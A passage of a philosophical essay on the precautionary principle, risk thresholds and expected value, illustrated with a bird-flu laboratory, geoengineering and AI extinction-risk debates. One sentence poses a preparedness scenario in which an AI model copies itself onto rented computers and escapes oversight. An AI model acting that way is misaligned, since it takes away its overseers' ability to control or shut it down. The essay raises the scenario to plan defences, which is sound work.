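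This objection is strong against a rule that treats every risk alike, but weaker against a precautionary safety assessment, because most side effects of a precaution fall far below the threshold for catastrophe. For example, a second airlock costs money, and a builder might be injured installing it. Those are good reasons to prefer a cheaper or safer airlock if one will do, but they don't trigger the rule that required the airlock. The rule can still lead to paralysis when the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe.

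Defenders of precaution have proposed several ways to deal with these harder cases. Sandin suggests applying the principle only to the danger relevant in the context. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation, the relevant danger is infection, so the prescription is precautionary even though heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Steel replies that this gives no reason to ignore resistance, which matters to anyone deciding how hospitals should use antibiotics. Sandin's suggestion also seems to confirm Sunstein's charge that the principle works only when people ignore some risks.

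Other defenders appeal to the common belief that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. They infer that the harm an activity does should count for more than the harm that follows from stopping it. Steel points out that the belief supports the opposite conclusion when applied to a government. A government acts when it regulates, so any harm that results is harm it has done. Its reason for regulating is a duty to protect people, which the belief treats as weaker than the duty not to harm them.

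### Steel's two tests

Steel bases his answer on proportionality, which he divides into two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution does not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires the regulator to choose the less costly of the consistent precautions.

Steel applies the consistency test to climate change. A version of the principle that restricts activities that could cause a catastrophe supports a carbon tax, because severe warming could do terrible harm to many millions of people. The same version would count against the tax if the tax could also be catastrophic. Steel thinks the tax would not be, because he estimates that an effective one would cost between 1 and 3.5 percent of global output by 2050.

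The bird-flu laboratory can go through both tests. Suppose the rule is that the regulator should not allow anything with a credible annual chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of starting a pandemic. She has five measures to choose from, with invented figures:

| Measure | Annual cost | Remaining risk from the laboratory | Risk from the measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff training | £100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | None credible |
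| Live vaccine for neighbours | £1 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Stricter containment | £3 million | 1 in 1 million | None credible |
| Weakened strain | £8 million | 1 in 2 million | None credible |
| Refusal | £20 million | None | 1 in 10 million |

The live vaccine fails the consistency test. Its weakened virus might regain strength and spread, as the virus in the oral polio vaccine occasionally has, and the chance of this is above 1 in 100,000. The rule that requires some precautionary measure therefore forbids this one. Refusal passes the test because the chance that another laboratory does the work and causes a pandemic is 1 in 10 million.

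Staff training also passes the consistency test and is by far the cheapest measure, but it leaves the laboratory's risk twenty times above the threshold. Steel's procedure rules it out because the regulator first sets a safety target and defines harm as missing that target. The regulator then selects the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. If the standard were "anyone can imagine this causing a pandemic", every measure in the table would fail. Under "credible estimates exceed the threshold", containment, the weakened strain and refusal all pass and meet the target. The regulator chooses containment because it is the cheapest of the three.

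The choice depends heavily on the risk limit. With a limit of 1 in 1.5 million, containment is no longer safe enough, and the regulator requires the weakened strain for £8 million. With a limit of 1 in 5 million, she refuses the licence at a cost of £20 million. Both decisions are consistent and efficient. The two requirements help regulators choose a measure once they have a version of the principle, but they don't establish which version is right or how high a "price of precaution" people should pay. Munthe (2015) makes this criticism of Steel in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*.

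If the limit were 1 in 100 million, even refusal would be too risky and no measure would pass. Steel says his consistency requirement eliminates versions of the principle that ban everything. Munthe thinks this is a mistake, because such a version has only been shown to be useless in practice, like a rule against torturing unicorns. The regulator needs a threshold that at least one option can meet whoever is right, so the disagreement matters more to a philosopher who wants to know whether the threshold was justified.

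The tests can also be inconclusive because people disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Manson, reviewing Steel's book, asks how anyone can compare an economic catastrophe with a health catastrophe. The carbon tax shows why this is a serious problem. Global output is now more than $100 trillion a year, so 3.5 percent of it is over $3.5 trillion. Fisher and Sandberg's definition of a serious global catastrophic risk includes losses of trillions of dollars, so under that definition the tax might fail its own test. Steel could reasonably reply that somewhat slower growth over decades is much easier to bear than a sudden loss of the same size, but then the harm condition has to specify more than the size of the loss.

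A broad definition of harm causes a similar difficulty. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) discusses a proposal by Kramer and colleagues, who require precautions to be consistent and proportional and to avoid being counterproductive. They would also count lost opportunities to spend resources differently as harms, an idea with a "potentially devastating" implication, according to the paper. The £3 million for containment might have paid for measles vaccines. If the regulator had to count the deaths those vaccines would have prevented, almost any expensive precaution would count as harmful. A threshold for catastrophe reduces this problem, because £3 million spent elsewhere will seldom prevent a pandemic.

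Finally, the regulator may not know how well the measures work. If some credible estimates of the risk under stricter containment were above her target and others below it, she would have to choose between paying for a measure that more clearly meets the target and paying for research.

### What research can establish

Munthe uses the term "knowledge gap" for a lack of information that matters to a decision. In Munthe's account, a decision-maker who faces one must either decide anyway or delay and try to close it. If she delays, she also has to choose how much time and money to spend. Delaying means paying for the research, losing or postponing whatever good the activity would have done, and accepting any new risk that the research creates.

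One of Munthe's examples is a new farm biotechnology that would reduce pesticide use but might have unknown effects on ecosystems. Farmers would keep spraying at the old rate while researchers studied those effects. So the regulator can't treat further research as a harmless default, and she should compare it with the other measures.

Research can easily fail to answer the regulator's question. Suppose the laboratory wants to prove from its own safety record that the annual chance of an escape is below 1 in 100,000. If the chance is *p* a year, the chance of *n* years without an escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident, the regulator needs this to be no more than 5 percent when *p* is 1 in 100,000, which requires about 300,000 years without an escape. A laboratory with exactly that risk would have about three escapes in that time, on average.

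Engineers get around this by testing the parts. If the virus can escape only when a filter and an airlock both fail in the same year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, the chance of both failing is 1 in 1 million. About 3,000 trouble-free years of service would be good evidence for each figure, and a few hundred laboratories with the same equipment could supply that in a decade. But the multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent. A power cut could disable both, and if that happened once in 10,000 years, the real risk would be about a hundred times higher than calculated. The regulator should therefore spend much of her research budget looking for shared causes of failure.

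She can also ask whether any realistic result would change her decision. If every likely outcome of a study would leave the highest credible estimate above her threshold, the study might be good science, but she has no reason to wait for it. Munthe accepts that this test identifies some knowledge gaps as harmless. He objects that it leaves most gaps unresolved, because a study of a poorly understood risk could nearly always reveal something important.

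### The black hole problem

For most decisions, deciding eventually becomes more important than being slightly more certain. Institutions can then set a rule, such as how much evidence a drug company has to submit, without proving that the amount is exactly right. Munthe thinks existential risks are different. If the harm is the end of humanity, or of almost everything valuable, nothing seems important enough to outweigh a little more certainty about avoiding it. Each such risk becomes a "black hole" that draws in all the time and money available.

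Steel's efficiency requirement doesn't solve this, because it favors cheaper ways to protect a society but doesn't specify when the society should stop spending on protection. Comparing existential risks doesn't help either, since each of them seems to justify spending everything. The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that people who worry about these risks want only a moderate amount of research. Munthe answers that they then have to explain why a moderate amount is enough, when their own argument appeals to how enormous the harm would be.

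His first solution relies on the idea of a "good enough" option. Suppose there are ten options for a new technology, from using it at once to never using it, with more and more research in between. If the sixth option is good enough, stopping earlier is irresponsible because a responsible alternative was available. Further research is hard to justify too, because it costs more and the decision was already sound. How much people should give up for more certainty also depends on their present situation. If there is no treatment for a serious disease, patients have a strong reason to accept a new drug on limited evidence. If a decent treatment exists, they can reasonably wait for more evidence.

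Munthe considers defining "good enough" as a compromise between the available options, but rejects this because an existential risk distorts the whole range, so a compromise between spending everything and spending nothing could still be ruinous. He prefers a fixed standard, under which people don't have to close public services, or stop providing clean drinking water and fighting antibiotic resistance, to prepare for an escape to other stars. Most readers will agree with that, but Munthe admits he hasn't worked out what the standard is.

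A risk threshold could serve as part of that standard. Once the highest credible estimate of the risk is below it, the regulator can stop investigating, even though more research would make her more certain. Munthe might object that the threshold is arbitrary, as he does when people ignore risks below a chosen probability. He also thinks any standard of evidence leads back to the question of how much research is enough. And if the estimates stay on both sides of the threshold for decades, the regulator still has no stopping point.

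His second solution, which he finds slightly more promising, is a practical one in which decision-makers set limits to the investigation before it starts, including conditions for ending it. He argues that people are reluctant to begin a huge project with no clear plan, so without limits they may do nothing about existential risks at all. Once they have begun a project, they find new reasons to extend it. The limits only have to be reasonable, and can be somewhat arbitrary, because they exist to counteract these tendencies.

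Munthe cites no studies of these tendencies and trusts readers to recognise them. They are plausible, and the solution doesn't depend on them entirely, since a published limit also makes it easier to hold a regulator to account. But the solution doesn't specify what happens when the time runs out. Suppose the bird-flu study has a limit of two years and £5 million. Slow research benefits the laboratory if it automatically gets its licence when the study ends without an answer, and benefits its opponents if the licence is automatically refused. The regulator should therefore announce the default along with the limit. For a risk that might exceed her threshold, the default should be whichever tested measure is most likely to be safe enough, even if it is not the cheapest.

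She also needs a way to reopen the question, because a danger can be discovered decades later, as happened with chlorofluorocarbons. An exit point should end the search for more evidence of the same kind, but it shouldn't stop anyone from considering a newly discovered mechanism.

### When the investigation is dangerous

In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States announced that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The experiments helped to answer the important question of whether the virus could evolve to spread between mammals, but they also created a virus that could. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for similar experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a new review process.

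Supporters of such gain-of-function experiments hope the results will help the world prepare for a natural pandemic. Suppose, with invented figures, that one experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic, and that the chance of a natural bird-flu pandemic over the next decade is 1 percent. The experiment reduces the total risk if its results cut the natural risk to below 0.99 percent. It might well be worthwhile, since that is a very modest improvement, but nobody could measure so small a change before or after the experiment.

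A regulator with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would not allow this experiment as it stands, whatever she thought of its benefits. She could ask for a safer study of the same question, such as comparing the genes of strains found in nature or putting a surface protein from a dangerous virus onto a particle that can't reproduce. These methods show how a mutation affects one step of infection, but they may not show whether the whole virus would spread. She therefore has to consider how much the more dangerous experiment would add to the safer ones, and whether that could change any decision about vaccines or surveillance.

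Even after the laboratory destroys its samples, its results could help someone else make the virus. The virus is most likely to escape while the work is going on, but published instructions remain available afterwards. The regulator should therefore settle who will see the results before it licenses dangerous research, while it can still refuse.

Geoengineering has a different difficulty. One proposal is to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Scientists could release a small quantity from a balloon, with very little harm, to see how the particles clump together and react with ozone. But they also need to know whether a full programme would disrupt rainfall over Asia or Africa, and natural swings in the weather would hide the effect of a small release. To detect a change, they would have to spray on a large scale for years, and by then the experiment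 would be hard to distinguish from a full programme.

A staged trial can't remove this uncertainty, because its early stages are safe but uninformative about the main danger. Stopping a large programme suddenly could also be harmful, since the warming it had been masking would return quickly. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo provides some evidence without any spraying. It put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere and cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two, but one eruption provides only limited evidence about the effects of decades of continuous spraying.

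For gain-of-function research, the important decision comes before the first experiment. For geoengineering, a regulator can reasonably allow small releases, but she should decide in advance how large a release can be before governments treat it as deployment. Otherwise, experiments could gradually grow into a geoengineering programme that nobody had decided to start.

### Monitoring and adapting

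In all these cases the regulator has to act before she knows enough. The monitor-and-adapt approach, from the field of decision making under deep uncertainty, is designed for this. Planners look for a plan that works tolerably in many possible futures, and agree beforehand on how to change it. The plan's main parts are signposts, the facts to watch; triggers, the levels that require action; and responses, the measures prepared in advance.

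For the bird-flu laboratory, a plan might include the following:

| Signpost | Trigger | Prepared measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blood tests for staff | One unexplained infection | Trace contacts and stop work that day |
| Tests of filters and airlocks | Two failures in a year | Suspend the licence until an outside inspection |
| Flu in wild animals | A similar strain spreads between mammals | Share vaccine data and review which experiments are now worth doing |

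The last row shows that adapting doesn't always mean becoming stricter. If nature produces a similar strain, secrecy protects people less and a vaccine becomes more urgent.

This kind of plan can greatly reduce the total risk. In the earlier example, a laboratory's method had a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous method had a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic in each experiment, so the total risk over a hundred experiments was about 6.3 percent. Suppose that a dangerous method also has a 20 percent chance in each experiment of infecting a worker without starting an outbreak, and that the regulator ends the programme the first time this happens. The chance that a dangerous method starts a pandemic before it causes such an infection is 1/(1 + 20), or about 4.8 percent. The total risk falls to about 0.10 × 0.048 = 0.48 percent.

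With a threshold of 1 percent for the whole programme, a regulator who had to make a single decision would reject the hundred experiments, but one who could monitor them and stop the programme would approve them. The second regulator would probably never have to intervene, because the method is probably harmless. But the calculation assumes that accidents usually give a warning first, that the blood tests detect it and that the laboratory then stops. If a dangerous method gave no warning, the total risk would still be 6.3 percent, even with monitoring.

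Preparing measures in advance matters because a warning may leave little time. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, the country's preparations did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. The paper argues that governments should prepare capabilities that are useful in many different crises, along with cheap protection against the worst ones. They mostly don't need to know which crisis is most likely. For instance, a government can imagine that an AI model has copied itself onto rented computers, and ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge and whether that agency could legally switch the computers off.

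In the paper's pilot study, the researchers judged that governments usually had to prepare the capabilities they needed beforehand to be able to use them in time. With so few ratings, this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it is a useful warning for a regulator whose plan includes suspending the licence. She should check that she has the authority to suspend it at a weekend, and that someone can store the virus safely when the work stops.

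Planners can also prepare for the wrong things. Of the 15 scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used to plan its capabilities, 12 involved terrorism, which made other disasters look less important. The paper tries to avoid this by using scenarios that differ in specified ways, such as whether the harm is intended. Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, and the paper includes a scenario for each. This makes the choice of scenarios more transparent, although somebody still has to select the questions.

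AI companies have adopted a version of this approach, known as "if-then commitments". A company promises to introduce specified safeguards if its model reaches a certain dangerous capability, without having to predict when that will happen. But the thresholds vary between companies, outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one, and competition gives each company a reason to interpret its own results generously. Any trigger has the same weakness if the people it would restrict also measure it, so the bird-flu regulator should send the blood samples to an independent laboratory.

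A government that doesn't want to act can also use monitoring as an excuse, by announcing that it is watching the situation. Steel says regulators must not compare the costs of different measures in a way that lets uncertainty justify continual delay. Each trigger in a monitoring plan therefore needs a date by which someone must review the evidence and either act or publish a reason for not acting.

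A single yes-or-no assessment is easier to enforce, since nobody has to keep watching and the laboratory can't gradually negotiate a trigger upwards. It is also unavoidable when an action can't be reversed. A regulator can suspend an experiment, replace a filter or let a licence expire, but she can't recall an organism that has spread through the wild or withdraw knowledge of how to build a virus once it is public. She can use monitoring to decide how the laboratory works from month to month, but before it releases anything that can spread by itself, or publishes a method that others could misuse, she has to rely on the evidence she already has.

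## The charge that expected benefits are ignored

Suppose the bird-flu laboratory could show that its work would very probably lead to a vaccine that saves a hundred thousand lives. The regulator would still refuse the proposal as it stands if the highest credible chance of a pandemic were above her threshold, even if the vaccine would save ten million. Critics call this irrational, because a rule based only on the risk of catastrophe can forbid an act whose expected gains far exceed its expected losses, and some of those gains may come from preventing other catastrophes.

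### The case for weighing everything together

The objection comes from expected utility theory, which *A Small Chance of Disaster* (Broome, 2013) defends as the right way to handle uncertainty. Under the older version of the theory, which Broome accepts, people should choose the option with the greatest expected goodness. The modern version, from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, replaces goodness with "utility", so that people may prefer a safe option to a gamble with slightly higher expected goodness. Both versions weight every outcome, good or bad, by its probability. Broome admits there are reasons to doubt the theory but considers it closer to the truth than its rivals.

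Unlikely disasters still count under the theory. A house will probably never catch fire, but a fire would be so bad that a small chance of one can justify buying an extinguisher. Broome complains that climate scientists concentrate on the most likely amount of warming, when an unlikely but much larger amount may matter more. So he agrees with defenders of precaution that a small chance of disaster can decide what to do. But he thinks a large enough benefit can always outweigh that chance, which a risk threshold doesn't allow.

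*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes the choices in which this matters most, where civilisation has to decide whether to take a risk that will greatly improve the human condition if it succeeds and could destroy civilisation if it fails. Baum compares such a "great downside dilemma" to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who is penniless and has an illness she can't afford to treat might reasonably play. How much risk is acceptable depends partly on how bad things will be without the gamble.

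Baum then imagines an artificial general intelligence, a machine that can reason across many domains, with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Without it, humanity would have a 60 percent chance of dying out from something else. A regulator who refused the machine because 50 percent is too high would make extinction more likely. This is the most damaging version of the charge, because the rule would then increase the risk it is supposed to reduce.

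Baum does not conclude that people should take such gambles. He also discusses geoengineering, where a war or pandemic could interrupt the spraying and cause rapid warming while the population was already in crisis. He thinks civilisation might survive the worst of ordinary warming but not this double catastrophe. In that case, he says, it may be best to abstain from geoengineering, however painful the warming becomes and however unlikely the interruption is. Taken literally, this absolutist rule is hard to reconcile with his sympathy for the sick gambler.

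### An example with three options

Suppose a catastrophe would do 5,000 units of harm, measured on the same scale as the benefits. A regulator can allow a project as proposed (A), allow it with strict limits (B) or ban it (C). If a project yields benefits of *G* and has probability *p* of causing the catastrophe, its expected value is *G* − 5,000*p*.

| Option | Gain | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value at the low estimate | Expected value at the high estimate |
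| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | 9.95 | −40 |
| B | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 5.995 | 1 |
| C | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin she chooses the ban, because A and B could each leave society almost 5,000 units worse off. If she maximises expected value, she chooses A at the low estimates of catastrophic risk and B at the high ones. If B is always ten times safer than A, she switches to B when A's chance of catastrophe reaches about 1 in 1,125. That figure is well inside the range of credible estimates, so she can't choose between A and B on expected value alone.

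Suppose she uses a cap of 1 in 1,000 on the highest credible probability. A exceeds the cap and B just meets it. She then compares the benefits of B and C and chooses B. This seems a good decision. Compared with A, she gives up about 4 units if the low estimates are right and avoids a loss of 41 if the high ones are. She still considers benefits, since they are her reason for preferring B to a ban.

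The cap looks much worse if A's gain is 1,000 instead of 10. A's expected value is then between 950 and almost 1,000, while B's is never more than 6. A ban would do better than A only if the chance of catastrophe were above 20 percent, which is twenty times the highest credible estimate. But the cap still excludes A, because the test doesn't depend on the size of the gain.

She could raise the cap to 1 in 100 for a whole class of projects that society badly needs. But if she raises it whenever a particular project's benefits seem to justify it, she is in effect maximising expected value. A defender of the cap has to explain why she should turn down the 1,000 units.

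### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner avoids much of the charge by applying maximin only under four conditions, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls. His everyday example is insurance, where people pay a premium they would hardly miss to avoid a loss they couldn't bear.

The most important condition here is that decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. If A gains 10 and B gains 6, a comfortable society might not care much about either gain, in which case maximin applies and the regulator bans both. If A gains 1,000, people presumably do care, so Gardiner's principle no longer applies. The principle is therefore stricter than the cap when the gains are small. It is also easier to defend, but only because the hard case, where the gains are large, has to be decided by some other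 rule.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. Maximin could then apply no matter how much A would gain. Someone who holds this view would reject the example, because it values the catastrophe at 5,000 units, and critics would say that she has assumed what she needed to prove.

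Others doubt that Gardiner has found the core of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) claims that his principle does not match people's intuitions about the main cases, and that a handful of practices from navigation, taken together, match them better.

Another difficulty is that Gardiner's realism condition treats a threat as either realistic or not. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, think such a division is too rigid. They give each possible state of the world a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1 to show how far it belongs on the list of possibilities. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1.

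Weighted maximin modifies maximin by multiplying each outcome by its degree of membership, so that far-fetched scenarios count for less. Dominitz and Manski find that this often goes wrong. They suggest that someone who chooses the option that is best in a certain scenario shouldn't abandon it merely because that scenario becomes more credible. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how weighted maximin can break this rule.

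A farmer can plant wheat, which yields 10 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, or barley, which yields 8 in a wet year and 5 in a dry one. She multiplies each yield by the credibility of that kind of year, which is 1 for dry and 0.1 for wet, and plants the crop whose lowest weighted yield is higher. The weighted yields for wet and dry years are 1 and 2 for wheat, and 0.8 and 5 for barley, so she plants wheat. If a wet year becomes fully credible, the lowest weighted yields are 2 for wheat and 5 for barley, so she switches to barley. She has given up the better crop for wet years because a wet year became more credible. Dominitz and Manski show that expected welfare and minimax regret, weighted in the same way, never have this problem.

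A less extreme approach gives the worst outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this attitude, which it calls risk-avoidance, supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. Risk-avoidance makes sense even for someone who knows the exact probabilities. But moderate risk-avoidance would not rule out A when A gains 1,000. Even if the regulator treated the catastrophe as five times more likely than the highest credible estimate, A would be worth 1,000 − 0.05 × 5,000 = 750 units.

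### Uncertain benefits and lost time

Defenders of the cap can reply that nobody knows A will gain 1,000 units. The people who forecast the benefits of a new technology often want to sell it, and they have no more experience of it than the people who forecast disaster. At the high estimates, A is better than B only if it gains more than 51 units, so she was right to refuse if the forecast is about twenty times too optimistic.

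Phillips-Robins gives a reason to expect large errors of this kind. He recommends that policymakers combine the forecast for a project with what they know about similar projects, and trust the forecast less when it is less precise. Suppose similar projects gain 10 units on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the forecast of 1,000 has a standard error of 200. If both follow a normal distribution, the forecast's weight is 20²/(20² + 200²), or about 1 percent. The best estimate of the gain is then 10 + 0.0099 × 990, or about 20 units. With that gain and the high estimate of risk, A's expected value is about −30.

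This is a good reason to distrust extraordinary promises, but not every large benefit is speculative. If the standard error were 20, the best estimate would be 505 units, and A would be better than B at both ends of the range. Phillips-Robins's heart drug is a realistic example because trials have already shown it will probably save thousands of lives. The same reasoning can also reduce extraordinary estimates of danger. A regulator who defends the cap this way has accepted that expected value is the right test and is disputing only the numbers.

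Another reply is that a society can often recover lost time but can't recover from extinction. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalized a version of this idea. They showed that when people expect to learn more, a reversible option has additional value because it lets them use what they learn. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a government that preserves a rainforest can still cut it down later, but one that cuts it down loses every other use for it.

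In the original example, where A gains 10, this argument supports a delay. If the low and high estimates are equally likely to be right, B is the best immediate choice, with an expected value of about 3.5. If the regulator first learns which estimates are right, she can choose A in one case and B in the other, for an average of about 5.5. She should therefore be willing to give up about 2 units to find out.

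If A gains 1,000, she no longer has this reason to wait. She would choose A whichever estimates were right, so learning which were right is worth nothing to her.

She might still wait if the time would make A safer. Suppose A yields 10 units a year for a century, and each year of delay loses one year's gain. At the high estimate, the expected loss from the risk is 50 units, so it would be worth waiting up to five years to remove the risk completely. At the low estimate, the expected loss is only 0.05 units, which justifies a delay of less than two days. If the cap pushes developers to make A safe within a few years, it may do little harm or even some good, but if they can't, the losses from delay keep growing.

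Steel's study of past decisions suggests that excessive caution has usually done little harm. He found that in cases critics describe as too precautionary, often nobody had introduced any regulation. Where regulators had acted, the measures were mostly narrow and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. By contrast, slow responses to real dangers have often led to serious and lasting harm. However, a history like this probably misses some of the harm caused by caution, because historians can count deaths from asbestos more easily than deaths that might have been prevented by a drug nobody pursued.

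Delay can also cause permanent losses, since a patient who dies waiting for the heart drug doesn't benefit when it arrives. Chisholm and Clarke add that inaction can be irreversible because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. The permanence of extinction is a reason to think it extremely bad, and the 5,000 units should already include that. At the high estimate, the catastrophe would have to cause a loss of more than 100,000 units for a ban to do better than A.

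### Unpleasant surprises

The estimates for A cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, argue that this can bias an ordinary risk analysis. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analyst who counts only known risks will rate poorly understood options too favourably. The precautionary principle could then be a useful rule of thumb for correcting the bias.

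Their model concerns a decision-maker who doesn't know about a possible hazard. In an example invented to fit the model, a project yields 10 units of benefit and has a 10 percent chance of causing damage, which she believes would be 20 units. She values the project at 10 − 0.10 × 20 = 8 and approves it. But the project has an even chance of having a hidden flaw, which would raise the damage to 200. The average damage is therefore 110, and the project is really worth 10 − 0.10 × 110 = −1.

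For 1 unit, she could commission a study that would reveal the flaw if there is one. She would then approve a sound project, worth 8, and reject a flawed one.

| Decision | True expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Approve without a study | −1 |
| Reject without a study | 0 |
| Study, then decide | 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 |

She can't work out these figures, because she doesn't know about the flaw. On her own figures, the study is a waste of money. But she may remember that earlier projects had problems she hadn't considered, and infer that this one may too. Grant and Quiggin call a rule ecologically rational if someone who could see all the possibilities would find that it does better than maximising expected value using only the decision-maker's limited information.

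Grant and Quiggin compare two such rules. Under the strong form, she rejects every strategy open to unfavourable surprises, provided she has a secure alternative. She then rejects even the study, because it could cost her 1 unit and end in a refusal. They consider this too conservative. Under their modified form, she may choose a risky strategy if it includes a fallback that limits the damage, so she can commission the study and withdraw if it reveals a flaw.

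The strong form can also do worse than no rule. If the hidden flaw raised the damage to 150 instead of 200, the project would be worth 1.5 without a study, and she would lose by rejecting it. The study would still be the best choice, with a value of 3.

This is a convincing reason to be more cautious with novel options, but it doesn't rule out A when A gains 1,000. At the high estimates, A is ahead of B by 949 units. An additional, unknown way for A to cause the same catastrophe would need a probability of about 19 percent to close that gap. Grant and Quiggin also assume, rather than show, that the decision-maker has learned from experience with similar projects that most surprises are unpleasant. A society's experience with medicine may be very different from its experience with industrial chemicals.

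The argument also depends on having a secure alternative. Grant and Quiggin say that without one, the principle might rule out every option. A ban on A is not secure if surprises can also occur without A, such as a new disease that A would have helped to cure. Even where a ban is secure, the modified rule favours a small trial that can be stopped, as long as the trial can't cause the catastrophe.

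Dominitz and Manski suggest another way to deal with unlisted possibilities. A decision-maker sets limits on how good or bad the results could be, instead of giving the possibilities a probability distribution. This suits a regulator who knows that something could go wrong but has no idea how likely it is. She still has to justify the limits, and she could exclude almost anything by setting the worst result bad enough.

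### The claims of people exposed to the risk

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump his car over an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and her family. She would obviously refuse. We can extend Häggström's example by supposing that a film company will pay the driver ten million pounds for the stunt. The payment raises the total expected benefit, but most people would still think he needs her permission.

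This defence is that the regulator may be wrong to add everyone's gains and losses together. If A's owners get the 1,000 units and other people bear the risk, those people can object however large the gain is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument about climate change by the philosopher Simon Caney. Affluent people receive almost all the benefits of high emissions, while the worst effects fall on people in poor countries whose basic rights already lack protection. Caney thinks people must avoid a plausible violation of human rights, however unlikely, if they can do so without violating anyone else's rights.

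Catriona McKinnon, another philosopher, extends this to future generations. She compares wasting money on unnecessary climate measures with a "Methane Nightmare" in which survival on Earth becomes very difficult. She argues that people should not leave their descendants in conditions they could not accept for themselves. Wasted money would be a burden, but people could still live together justly.

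The rise in A's gain weakens these arguments less than the others, because they don't depend on the gain being small. They are weaker when the same people receive the benefits and bear the risks. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 5,000 inhabitants of an island, while A would otherwise save 1,000 of them from a disease. Nobody knows which 1,000. Each islander has a 20 percent chance of needing A to survive and, at the high estimate, a 1 percent chance of dying because of it. They would have good reason to agree to A, and a regulator who refused it could hardly say she was protecting their interests.

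McKinnon's comparison changes in the same way, because on the island the worst result of unnecessary caution is 1,000 deaths, which is much more serious than wasted money. The philosopher Stephen John would reply that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to do them good. But the islanders could release the government from its duty not to harm them if they all agreed to the risk.

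Such agreement is very hard to get in practice because, as Häggström points out, any one person could veto the technology. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which voters are well informed about the risk.

Rights do not support the cap itself either. Caney's rule applies however small the probability is, so it would seem to exclude B as well as A. A regulator who wants to allow B has to say that people's claims weaken as the risk falls. She then has to explain why a 1 in 1,000 chance is small enough and a 1 in 100 chance is too large, even when the option with the larger risk would benefit them far more.

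### Applying the threshold to inaction

In Baum's case, a machine has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but a future without it has a 60 percent chance of extinction. If the regulator applies her threshold to every option, including doing nothing, both options fail. She then needs a second rule for cases where no option is safe enough. The obvious one is to choose the least dangerous option, which here is the machine.

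The same approach can solve the example with three options, depending on where the 1,000 units come from. Suppose A's whole gain comes from preventing a different catastrophe, which would also mean a loss of 5,000 units. Then A must reduce the chance of that catastrophe by 20 percentage points, because 0.20 × 5,000 = 1,000. The chance without A is at least 20 percent, so the risk under a ban is far above the cap of 1 in 1,000. If B does nothing about the other catastrophe, B exceeds the cap too. A's own risk is at most 1 percent, so the regulator can choose A as the least dangerous option. Here a consistent precautionary rule gives the same answer as expected value.

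The rule can conflict with expected value when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose credible estimates of the machine's danger ran from 10 to 90 percent, while estimates for a future without it ran from 50 to 70 percent. The midpoints would still be 50 and 60 percent, but a regulator who compared the highest estimates would refuse the machine because 90 is more than 70. She would choose the better-understood danger even though it was probably the larger one.

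People already make arguments of this kind about AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a chance of up to 2 percent that AI development leads to extinction, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström reports that Aaronson justifies this partly by the hope that AI will save humanity from other dangers. If that were the only benefit, AI would have to reduce the risk of extinction from other causes by at least 2 percentage points to be worth a 2 percent risk.

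Häggström thinks that the current risk is far higher, well into double-digit percentages, and that developers should have to show otherwise. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

A regulator should also be suspicious when a developer says that things are desperate without its product, because there may be safer ways to reduce the same danger. Baum recommends improving the general human condition, for example by cutting emissions or helping the poor, partly because people in less desperate circumstances have less reason to gamble on a dangerous technology. If better hospitals and stockpiled medicines could remove most of the 20 percent risk, the case for A would be much weaker.

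Applying the threshold to inaction does not help if A's gain consists of ordinary benefits, such as higher incomes or cures for common diseases. A ban on A then stays within the threshold, A exceeds it, and the regulator gives up the whole 1,000 units. Those benefits may include saving a very large number of lives. If a disease that A would cure kills 100,000 people a year, a million will die in a decade without any single event that looks like a catastrophe. At least in cases like this, critics are right that the cap sacrifices something important.

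### When expected value is itself precautionary

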